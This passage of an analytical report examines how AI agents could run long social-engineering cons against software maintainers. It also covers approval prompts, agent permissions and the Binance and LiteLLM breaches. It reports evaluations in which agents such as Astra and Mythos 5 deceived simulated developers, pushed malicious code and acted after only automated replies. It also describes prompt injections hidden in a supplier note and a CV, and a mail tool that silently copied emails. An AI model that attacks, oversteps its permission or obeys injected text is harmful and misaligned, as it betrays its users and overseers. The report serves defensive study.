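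In that earlier round, Astra attempted such attacks in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited internet access. A clear instruction thus removed nearly all of the behaviour. This is encouraging for a company that runs an honest agent, but it does not protect a maintainer from someone who gives the agent the opposite instruction.

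Astra also tended to ask before it overstepped. In a set of cases chosen because they were likely to lead to trouble, it tried to get permission 81% of the time. In 27%, it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Gooding quotes a researcher at the Institute as saying that it sometimes did so after recognising in its reasoning that the replies were automated.

By October the Institute had compared eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and Astra in 32%, while none of the other six did so in more than 8%. Astra's three figures (12%, 29.2% and 32%) come from different rounds of testing, so they are not evidence that the model got worse.

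In 89% of the October runs, Astra's reasoning correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked so freely because it had worked out that nobody would be hurt, so all of its figures may overstate how readily it would attack on the real internet. But in July, Mythos 5 called real people simulated and attacked them, so a model that holds back only when it believes people are real could still attack real people by mistake.

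The newer Anthropic models almost never attacked, but they were also much more likely to recognise that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had only become better at spotting tests.

The most practical finding for a gatekeeper is that routine obstacles to creating an identity evidently still stop some agents. When newer Anthropic models gave up, it was mostly because they judged that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly stopped because something got in its way. In one run, it could not get an email account to work, and a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to block automated sign-ups, prevented it from opening a GitHub account. In July, however, the same model got several accounts on the real GitHub.

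The simulations measured what agents attempted, not whether the attempts would have worked. The developers Astra deceived were played by other AI models. A real maintainer might have been more suspicious, or more tired and therefore easier to deceive.

### How long an agent can keep it up

No AI is publicly known to have kept up a con for years, or even for the six months that the false trading firm spent on Drift. The volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment knew their false friend for seven days, Kai Gritun's burst of activity lasted two weeks, and the agents in UK AISI's incident were active on the internet for about four days. A simulated campaign may represent a longer period, but the agent completes it in a single run.

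Memory could be one obstacle. The WhatsApp agent, which worked from its own daily summaries, forgot a name and repeated an introduction within a week. A co-maintainer may have to recall why the project rejected a design 18 months earlier. But the WhatsApp agent ran on much older models than those in the July tests. Poor memory also matters less in open-source work than in private chat, because the mailing list and code history are public and an agent could reread the whole record before each reply.

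Restraint may be harder, because a long con needs an agent that does honest work for a year or more and asks for nothing. Mythos 5 had a task to finish and turned to malicious code and fake supporters within days. Nobody has published a test of such restraint, and a realistic one would be difficult to run ethically. The kernel developers were furious at the University of Minnesota over five emails, and this experiment would take up a volunteer maintainer's time and exploit their trust for many months. Researchers could use simulated maintainers instead, but the result would then depend on how well a model imitates a person's growing reliance on a colleague.

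Scam workers already use a language model to draft their messages, then pass the victim to a senior colleague when it is time to take the money. Someone infiltrating a project could divide the work in the same way, leaving routine patches and friendly replies to an agent while a person chose the target and decided when to attack. A better model could later take over the account and its record, much as the later agents in July took over accounts from an earlier one. This arrangement seems more likely than a fully automated long con, and none of its technical steps is new.

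The lack of a known case is still weak evidence that no such campaign is under way. Kai Gritun attracted attention because it worked so fast. An agent that sent two sound patches a month to one tired maintainer would look like a good volunteer, and it would not yet have done anything wrong. If someone started such a campaign in January 2026 and kept to Jia Tan's timetable, the backdoored release would come out in about May 2028.

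## How agent deployments change the attacker's gains and costs

Lowering the cost of building trust lets an attacker target people who were not worth the effort before. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much the pool of targets grows. Let p be the probability that the con ends in authorization, G the attacker's gain if it does, and C the cost of building trust, which the attacker bears whether or not the con works.

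Expected profit = pG − C

The attacker breaks even when pG equals C. The least valuable target worth attacking is therefore

G* = C/p

As an invented example, suppose a con run by skilled people costs $300,000 and works one time in ten, so G* is $3 million. If an AI agent carries out most of the con, the cost drops to $30,000, but the agent is less convincing and succeeds only one time in twenty. G* falls fivefold, to $600,000, because the cost fell tenfold while the chance of success only halved. In general, smaller targets become worth attacking whenever the cost falls by a larger factor than the chance of success.

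The skilled people are still the better investment against large targets. Against a target worth $10 million, they would make an average profit of $700,000, compared with $470,000 for the agent. The two methods are equally profitable against a target worth $5.4 million. This kind of automation would mostly endanger mid-sized targets that used to be too small to be worth attacking.

G depends on what the attacker can reach through a project, so the project's size is a poor guide to it. XZ Utils was a small project used almost everywhere. A little-known email tool for agents could likewise be worth more than $600,000 to an attacker if a few of its users had connected it to the right company accounts.

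The model assumes that the attacker wants money. Whoever ran Jia Tan may have wanted access for spying, and it is hard to put a monetary value on that. The model suits North Korean groups better, since theft is one of their government's main sources of revenue, according to a report by the security firm CertiK summarised in Modern Consensus' *North Korean Hackers ‘Industrialized’ Crypto Theft*.

### What an agent adds to the gain

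The effects described so far change only C and p. Agents may also raise G, because a person who authorizes an agent can give an attacker more than a person who approves a single change or payment.

An agent needs credentials to do its work, and an attacker who controls the agent can use them. Examples include the inherited permissions in Microsoft's identity system and the access tokens that one agent took over from another in the UK AI Security Institute's July incident.

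An agent's permission can also outlast the moment when someone granted it, as it did in the old Claude Cowork sessions that Michael and Roesner tested. The Drift attacker exploited lasting approvals, but those came from people. The prediction that attackers will wait and exploit an agent's standing permission in the same way still rests on analogy.

An agent's speed would help an attacker only where the attacker does not yet know what to do. The Drift theft was too fast for people to stop, but the attacker had prepared the transactions in advance, and an ordinary script could have sent them. An agent could search an unfamiliar network, find the next password and try it within minutes, while a person might take days and give the defenders time to notice. The Institute's tests suggest that current models can do much of this. No public account of the Drift theft, or of the larger one at Binance,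 describes the thieves using an agent this way.

A single agent may connect to many systems that a company would otherwise keep apart. The Binance theft is the main evidence that attackers can exploit this, although few details are public.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. Binance published its findings on 3 November, and *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes them at length.

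The attack began in June with malware rather than a con. An engineer who ran systems for the wallet team, "Engineer A" in the report, clicked on a search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software on Macs. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. That was a sound response, but it couldn't undo what the attackers had already learned about Engineer A's job and who else worked on the wallets.

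In September the attackers approached "Engineer B", who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director wrote to him on a genuine recruitment site, where his profile showed that he worked at Binance. A supposed human resources representative held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win his trust. He also had a video call with the supposed chief executive of the company, which did not exist, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

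Near the end of an interview held over a chat app, the interviewer told Engineer B to download a coding assignment. He downloaded it to his work computer, and setting it up installed malware that Binance's security software missed.

On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more machines. One belonged to Engineer A, whom they had now compromised twice, and the other to "Engineer C", who wrote wallet software. On Engineer A's machine they found a token for deploying containers (self-contained packages of software) on Binance's servers.

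They used the token nine days later. Between 17:15 and 19:56 on 29 October they logged on to Engineer C's computer, deployed a container with Engineer A's token and ran a script against the service that signs transactions for Binance's wallets. From 20:05 to 20:09 UTC, they took 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five of the exchange's hot wallets, which are connected to the internet. They also took bitcoin, as well as about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP from other wallets.

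After an internal alert about the large transfers, Binance moved to suspend withdrawals but could not stop every transfer. Reuters, in a report carried by The Korea Times as *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), says that the attackers manipulated the account with 50 signing transactions and that having to build new procedures for revoking authorisations slowed Binance down. The last unauthorised transfer went out at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first. A company that had practised revoking authorisations might have saved much of the money.

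The day after the theft, Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that it had found no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The attackers apparently did not need the keys, because they had reached the service that used them.

The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies it.

The attackers spent months preparing the Binance theft, but only part of that preparation was a con. Their relationship with Engineer B lasted a few weeks at most before he ran the file, and he never approved a withdrawal. A person familiar with the theft told Reuters that only a limited number of engineers had direct access to the wallets. The method is closer to the fake job interviews of Contagious Interview than to Jia Tan's two years of useful work. The attackers needed somebody at Binance with a work computer and a reason to run a stranger's code, and they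 could get from that computer to the wallets themselves.

### What the internal AI tool contributed

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. It reports that on 20 October the attackers reached the tool through Engineer B's computer and used it to compromise the other two engineers' machines.

That is a smaller role than some of the coverage suggests. Constantin opens the article by saying that the hackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, but in the article's timeline they did that nine days later, with stolen credentials and a script. The tool helped them move from the computer of an engineer they had fooled to the computers of engineers who mattered more.

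The press accounts do not explain how. The tool may have been an agent that could run commands on colleagues' machines, or the attackers may have altered something the tool sent to its users. The tool may also have been an ordinary internal service with too much access, in which case the AI model inside it hardly mattered. Binance rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which is consistent with any of these explanations.

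Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said on 28 November that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), citing Yahoo Finance, reports that she said the theft may have been linked to overly broad access granted when Binance introduced its AI tools, though the company had not yet established the final technical cause.

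If she is right, the most important approval came from whoever decided how much access the tools should have. The attackers only had to fool someone who could use the tools afterwards. They did not have to deceive the person who approved the access, or even know who it was. Before the AI push, an engineer with no access to the wallets might have been of little use to them. A deployment like this raises G for the people around the gatekeeper as well.

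Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the one new thing about the theft was that the victim had AI. He said the fake recruiter, the poisoned download, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permission were all familiar, and "none of it required a model". He called it the first large incident in which the public record even raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

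Segal's reading fits the published facts better than that of Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, who blames the attackers' AI. "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," Zhao told Yahoo Finance, in an interview that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) covered. He may be right about hacking in general, and the false recruiters could easily have used a model to write their messages without Engineer B being able to tell. But nothing in the published facts depends on the attackers having AI. Segal's reading is also less comfortable for Binance, because a company can change its own permissions.

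### LiteLLM: agent software compromised without a con

Many agents depend on LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program use models from different AI companies through one interface. A program that does this usually has access to the API keys for several paid accounts.

In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The code in them collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials from the machines that installed it. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the same attackers had compromised a few days earlier. Trivy ran in LiteLLM's automated build process, which had access to the token for publishing releases.

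The attackers seem to have obtained LiteLLM's publishing rights without deceiving a person. The maintainers reasonably trusted a scanner, and the attackers did not have to befriend them. Users were deceived only into believing that the release was genuine.

The case is good evidence that software used by agents is a valuable target, because it runs close to so many credentials. It is also good evidence that an attacker may not need a long con to get them. The same goes for postmark-mcp and Axios, where impersonation was enough.

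### When a con is the wrong choice

The break-even formula only determines whether a con would be profitable. A sensible attacker also considers whether another method would be more profitable. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the attacker could instead buy or steal a password for $5,000, with a 2% chance that it leads to the same access.

| Method | Cost (C) | Chance of success (p) | Break-even gain (G*) | Most profitable of the three when the gain is |
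|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con run by people | $300,000 | 10% | $3 million | Above $5.4 million |
| Automated con | $30,000 | 5% | $600,000 | About $830,000 to $5.4 million |
| Stolen credentials | $5,000 | 2% | $250,000 | $250,000 to about $830,000 |

The automated con breaks even at $600,000, but a stolen password makes more money until the target is worth about $830,000. If passwords became a little cheaper or more useful, the con would be the best choice for even fewer targets. A long con makes most sense where there is no password to steal, or where a stolen one would stop working quickly, as the Axios attacker's access did.

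Attackers can also combine the methods, as they did at Binance. The June infection cost them little more than the price of an advertisement. It didn't get them into Binance, but they learned from it which employees to pursue, so the September interviews presumably took less effort and were more likely to work.

Making the con ten times cheaper would barely change attackers' incentives to go after a target as rich as Binance. Binance said that it and its partners had frozen about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, which left the thieves with roughly $3.45 billion. With that payoff, a $300,000 con would break even if it worked once in 11,500 attempts. Binance also said that it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. Even if each had cost the attackers $300,000, which is very unlikely, the failures would have cost about $17 million in total, or half a percent of what the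 thieves still had.

The thieves will not keep all of the $3.45 billion. By late November, according to InternetUA, more than $600 million had passed through THORChain, a service that exchanges one cryptocurrency for another without identifying its users, and analysts expected the laundering to take months or years. The US Justice Department had sued for the forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion. In the model, G should include only the stolen money that the attacker can expect to be able to spend, which for cryptocurrency thieves is well below the total stolen.

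### Whether attackers have moved to smaller targets

If AI has made cons much cheaper, attackers should be pursuing more targets that were once not worth the effort. The evidence for this is mixed and rather poor.

OECD's *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026), a summary written by AI, describes how hackers stole about $100,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet company after deceiving its employees with AI-generated messages and impersonations. If the attack had a 5% chance of success, a $100,000 gain would justify spending at most $5,000, so either the attack cost very little or the hackers had hoped to steal more. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because they took the money from the company's internal wallets and did not reach its users' funds, which were probably worth more.

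CertiK's report suggests the opposite trend. According to Modern Consensus's summary, North Korean hackers have lately made fewer attacks and aimed them at the most valuable targets. CertiK counted $2.6 billion stolen in 18 months, including $1.5 billion from a single theft at the exchange Bybit in 2025. The count evidently predates the Binance theft, and including it would make the losses far more concentrated in a few large thefts.

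Both trends could be real. North Korea's best teams are scarce, and the model predicts that they will keep attacking the largest targets while cheaper methods spread to smaller ones. But lists of thefts are poor evidence about smaller targets, because the few largest cases make up most of the stolen money and a small company that loses $100,000 may never tell anyone.

AI may also be saving attackers money on work other than building trust. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) covered two thefts in April 2026 that together brought in almost $600 million. According to TRM Labs, the attackers appeared to have used AI to choose their targets and design the attacks. Choosing targets well raises the average G without making any single con cheaper, and it could draw attackers towards small organizations that control a lot of money.

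Binance, in research published before the theft, cites an estimate that a scam using AI takes 4.5 times as much money as one without it. The estimate does not show that AI caused the whole difference. Larger and better-organised gangs are probably more likely to use AI, and most of their victims are members of the public, who do not have a colleague to check with.

### What AI does for the defenders

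Defenders can use the same technology to raise G* again. In the example, an automated con that succeeds 5% of the time breaks even at $600,000. To restore the old threshold of $3 million, defenders would have to cut its chance of success to 1%, by stopping four out of every five cons that would otherwise have worked.

That is demanding but reasonable. A quick scan by Claude saved the Rust maintainer in June, at almost no cost. Large companies do the same on a larger scale. OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) reports that Binance used more than 100 AI models to block $10.53 billion in risky funds and stop 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts between early 2025 and early 2026.

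A few months later the same company lost $6.3 billion. The two facts are compatible, because those systems mostly protected customers from scams, whereas the thieves got in through an engineer's laptop. Still, the total number of blocked attempts is weak evidence about p for the attempt that matters. Most of the 22.9 million were presumably crude and repetitive, and a fake employer who talks to one engineer over several interviews gives a filter much less to detect.

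There is some evidence that attackers gain more from AI than defenders do. Binance's researchers pointed to EVMbench, a test on cryptocurrency software, where GPT-5.3-Codex exploited flaws 72.2% of the time and detected them about half as often. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.3-Codex. The test measures skill with code, so it has little bearing on whether AI can help someone recognize a fake recruiter.

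The simplest defence against the Binance interview needed no AI. Segal advised never running unknown code on a work computer and using a disposable virtual machine instead, which is a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. He thought trying to spot a fake interview was hopeless, since a real coding interview also asks people to download and run things.

He also noticed that the lure discourages victims from speaking up. To report a problem, an employee has to admit to interviewing elsewhere on a company laptop. Segal had no information about whether this happened at Binance. He proposed that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

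Binance has been stricter. After the theft it tested its staff with simulated phishing and other tricks, and seven employees failed. InternetUA reports that each received a serious warning and was told that a second failure could lead to dismissal. This threat may make people more careful, which lowers p, but it may also discourage them from reporting a real mistake. An attacker who has nine undisturbed days on a network, as at Binance, can do much more than one whose victim reports the mistake the same day.

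### Running many cons at once

The strongest economic case for automation is that an attacker can run more cons for the same money. In the example, an attacker could run ten automated cons for the $300,000 that one con run by people costs. If each automated con independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, compared with 10% for the single con run by people.

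One operator's false identities are unlikely to be independent, because they tend to share features such as a writing style, a way of naming accounts or a source of money. Overlapping addresses linked the OpenJS emails, and a money trail linked the Drift theft to an earlier one. Once someone exposes one identity, people start looking for the others.

Suppose each identity has a 5% chance of being found out, and finding one exposes them all before they pay off. With ten identities, each con succeeds only if the other nine also go undetected, so its chance of success drops from 5% to about 3.2% and G* rises from $600,000 to about $950,000. With 50 identities, the chance is 0.4% and G* is about $7.4 million, which is higher than for the con run by people. The advantage over that con disappears at a little over 30 identities.

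An attacker can avoid this by keeping the identities separate, with different accounts, histories and habits, but that takes money and attention, which raises C again. The calculation also depends on someone connecting the identities. Open-source projects have no routine way to share information about newcomers, and even the large review of the University of Minnesota's patches missed one of its addresses. The more often maintainers tell each other about odd approaches, including the ones they turned down, the fewer identities an attacker can sustain.

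## How people decide on an agent's requests

Each con still depends on someone approving a request, however many identities the attacker uses. The user of an AI agent may answer dozens of requests a day, each based on only a line or two of text.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. If the user says yes, the auditor gets the data that the user wanted to hold back.

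### What a request leaves out

The request in the invoice example is accurate, but it describes only the last step. To find the problem, the user would have to open the file or work out which earlier step produced it.

Even a single step can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it approves everything inside the script. Similarly, Drift's signers seem to have misunderstood the transactions they signed. Of the 290 incident reports the paper examined, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to help (a few reports fall under both). The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show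 how often prompts work.

The user may not know how long an approval lasts, or may be unable to revoke it. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 systems they surveyed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Another two systems update their rules from the user's answers but don't let the user undo the update.

### Ask each time, allow by rule, allow everything

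The most cautious design asks the user to approve each action, which gives the user the most control but also the most work. When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT's chat mode in early summer 2026, it asked for approval of every action that needed permission, and they found no way to approve anything in advance.

Many agents let users write rules that approve some requests automatically. A narrow rule, such as one that lets the agent run a program that tidies the layout of code, gives the agent little power. But people often write broad ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule allowing shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly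 as permissive.

Users can also turn off the prompts, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off. Michael and Roesner could not set any permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser. The agent opened Gmail there without the approval it needed elsewhere.

Automatic review by a second AI model is a compromise between these designs, but users don't always know when it is on. Michael and Roesner saw Claude's chatbot create an email draft without asking them, even though they had selected its "Needs approval" setting. They could prevent this only by removing the chatbot's access to the tool. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, automatic review was off until the user switched it on.

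### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most requests are harmless, so even a careful user would accept nearly all of them, and the high rate isn't alarming by itself.

How people respond to a request they should refuse is a better measure. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

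The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. They did know someone was evaluating them, though not on what. People are probably more careful with their own computers, but even people three times as careful would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always seem to take the same care when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A developer can still inspect code after the agent has written it, but a command that reads a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents approved actions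 without close review more often than those who did not, perhaps because the heaviest users are the most likely to have heard of an incident.

Automatic approval becomes more common with experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Some of that rise may occur because people who distrust an agent are unlikely to keep using it that long.

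Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they still supervise the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong. That is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Someone watching whether the work gets done could easily miss a tool that does its job and also steals data.

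Maintainers who review agents' pull requests show a similar change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten such requests over seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of human contributors' pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

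Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. The agents received updates during 2025, so the reviewers may have been right to relax. A patient attacker benefits either way, because a reviewer who relaxes for good reasons after a hundred sound changes is no better prepared for a malicious one than a reviewer who has stopped reading.

### The tool that changes after approval

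People give standing permissions to tools that have worked well for them, but those tools can later change. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, notes that current applications do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. An attacker could publish a useful tool, wait until users stop checking its requests, and then alter it.

Harmless tools often change too. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertised to agents, and two in five had done so silently. Another 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of this is presumably routine maintenance, so an alert for every change would soon become one more prompt that people accept without reading. Silent changes still deserve some attention, because servers with them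 had three times the odds of a serious security weakness.

The best-known agent tool to turn malicious is postmark-mcp, the imitation email package. After 15 harmless versions, the publisher added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address they controlled.

Koi Security warned that a tool like this can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Postmark, the company whose name the package used, said that the impostor had "built trust over 15 versions". Those versions were uploaded over only about two days, which a user could have seen by checking the upload dates.

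The reach of the package is less certain. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total, and Koi Security reported 1,500 a week. The two figures are consistent, since the package was only about a week old. Koi Security then guessed that a fifth of the downloads were in active use, and that about 300 organizations were together sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. This guess is probably too high, because automated systems also download packages and one organization may download the same package several times. A public database of malicious packages listed it on 26 September (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025), nine days after the bad version came out. The publisher deleted the package from npm, but that did not remove the copies people had already installed.

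Approval prompts would hardly have helped these users, even if they had read every email before approving it. The agent would have shown them the correct message and the customer's correct address. The package added the extra recipient after that, inside its own code, where neither the agent nor the user could see it. The choices that mattered were installing the package and accepting the new version.

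The case is therefore good evidence that a tool can change under an existing permission, but not that attackers wait months to change it. The figures on experience suggest that waiting would help them, since more users would have stopped checking by then.

### Whether people notice a deceptive agent

Users of postmark-mcp had nothing suspicious to notice. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when there is something to notice. The researchers recruited 303 people online, and each completed three of nine tasks with the help of an AI agent, which the researchers had tampered with in every task. In a hiring task, for example, hidden text in a CV skewed the agent's ranking of candidates. In a programming task, the agent recommended a malicious software package.

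Each participant got one of three warnings, and the researchers later asked whether anything had seemed unusual, counting "unsure" as a yes. Among those who got a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% could correctly explain what had happened. The share who noticed something rose to 20% with a reminder beside every answer, and to 25% with an alert that stopped the work when the agent produced something suspicious.

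The paper elsewhere counts 85 of the 303 participants as having noticed an attack, so these percentages probably refer to tasks, not people. It also gives the sizes of the three groups as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. So the order of the three warnings is easier to believe than the exact differences between them.

The alert worked much better when the participant could easily check the agent's output. In a web search task, it raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50%. For a travel booking, where checking meant comparing several options, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Such an alert also requires software to detect the problem first. In the experiment, the researchers had planted the attacks, whereas a real system would miss some and interrupt people over harmless output.

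Participants who saw the reminders or alerts but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-protected system. Li and colleagues also report that technical specialists noticed the attack less often than other people (6.8% against 9.6% with the opening notice). The difference is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support the hope that experts will catch what others miss.

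### Showing the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tried to improve the requests that people judge. In a test they published in November 2026, 80 unpaid volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, using one of four versions of the approval screen. Half of the requests would have broken a limit the user had set.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
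|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version of the screen quotes the user's instruction to send summary totals only. It names the exact file and recipient, taken from a trusted record rather than the agent's description. One statement just above the approval buttons explains that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries behind that statement. The screen doesn't label the action as forbidden or allowed, so the reviewer still decides.

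Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence for that is weak. After statistical adjustment, people using the last screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people reading the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people made 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with each of the two screens.

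The volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than a normal user, because half the requests were bad. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to be the main danger when violations are rare, and nobody has yet tested the screen in that situation.

The software behind the screen did better than the people reading it. It tracks which files the agent made from which data, and in a separate test it flagged 107 of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions by itself, the number of malicious runs that ended in an unauthorized action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one AI model and from 58 to 7 with another. It also stopped a few legitimate tasks. These results depend on the software seeing everything the tools do. When part of the record was missing, it caught 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%. To catch postmark-mcp, it would have needed to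 see the email the package actually sent, because the agent's request contained only the proper recipient.

### The case for fewer requests

More informative prompts take longer to read. At the speed of Hossain's volunteers, a user who got 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes on the consequence screen, compared with 27 minutes on the short description. Few people would keep that up for long, but at ten requests a day, the consequence screen would take under six minutes.

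The evidence on habit supports asking users for approval less often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that too many uninformative prompts push users into always allowing requests. Anthropic's data suggest that people exercise judgment over larger questions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Many of those users probably rejected a plan because it was poor, not because it was dangerous, but they had evidently read it.

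Requests that people no longer see still need a decision. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands given to the paid testers. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed.

Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorized, the automatic reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic admitted that switching to automatic review is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

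Automatic review is also a weak defence against a trusted tool that has turned malicious. Claude Code's reviewer judges an action from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. If the user asks the agent to send an email and the agent calls the installed email tool, the reviewer has no reason to block the call, so it would probably have missed postmark-mcp as well.

If agents asked less often, people would at least have more time for the decisions that a long con depends on, such as whether to install a tool or expand its permissions. Developers seem willing to let agents ask less often if they have some protection. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses asked for agents with firm limits, or agents whose actions people could observe or undo.

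The developer who installed a contributor's email tool for the whole team would have learned from a good request that the tool would handle every reply to a customer. The developer might well have installed it anyway, because the contributor had been helpful for a year.

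## Checking the person: track record, references and identity

The developer with the email tool took a year of friendly help as evidence that the contributor was honest. That help is good evidence only if a dishonest person would have found it harder to keep up.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the logic for employers, who can see an applicant's education but not how productive they will be. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises an applicant's pay by 1, so the less productive won't get the education if y* is above 1, and the more productive will if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly, even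 though the education in the example teaches them nothing useful.

The sorting works only because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost them the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

### What months of good work can prove

For a would-be maintainer, the equivalent of education is months of useful work. There is one complication. Spence's applicants all earn the same wage for qualifying, while an attacker may value commit access far more than a volunteer does. If access is worth B to someone and each month of work costs them c, they will keep going for up to B/c months. A project that requires t months of work separates the two groups only if

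B/c for attackers < t < B/c for honest volunteers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a volunteer values commit access at $5,000 and gives up $500 worth of spare time each month to earn it. The volunteer will stay for up to ten months. An attacker pays someone $10,000 a month to do the same work, for a 10% chance of stealing $3 million. That chance is worth $300,000, so the attacker will continue for up to 30 months, even though each month costs twenty times as much. A project would have to require more than 30 months of work to deter the attacker, and by then the volunteer would have quit.

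This is too pessimistic about volunteers, many of whom enjoy the work and would do it for years without reward. It also understates how well a service requirement deters lazy attackers. A few months of required work would probably have put off right9ctrl and whoever wrote the OpenJS emails, but not an attacker who was being paid.

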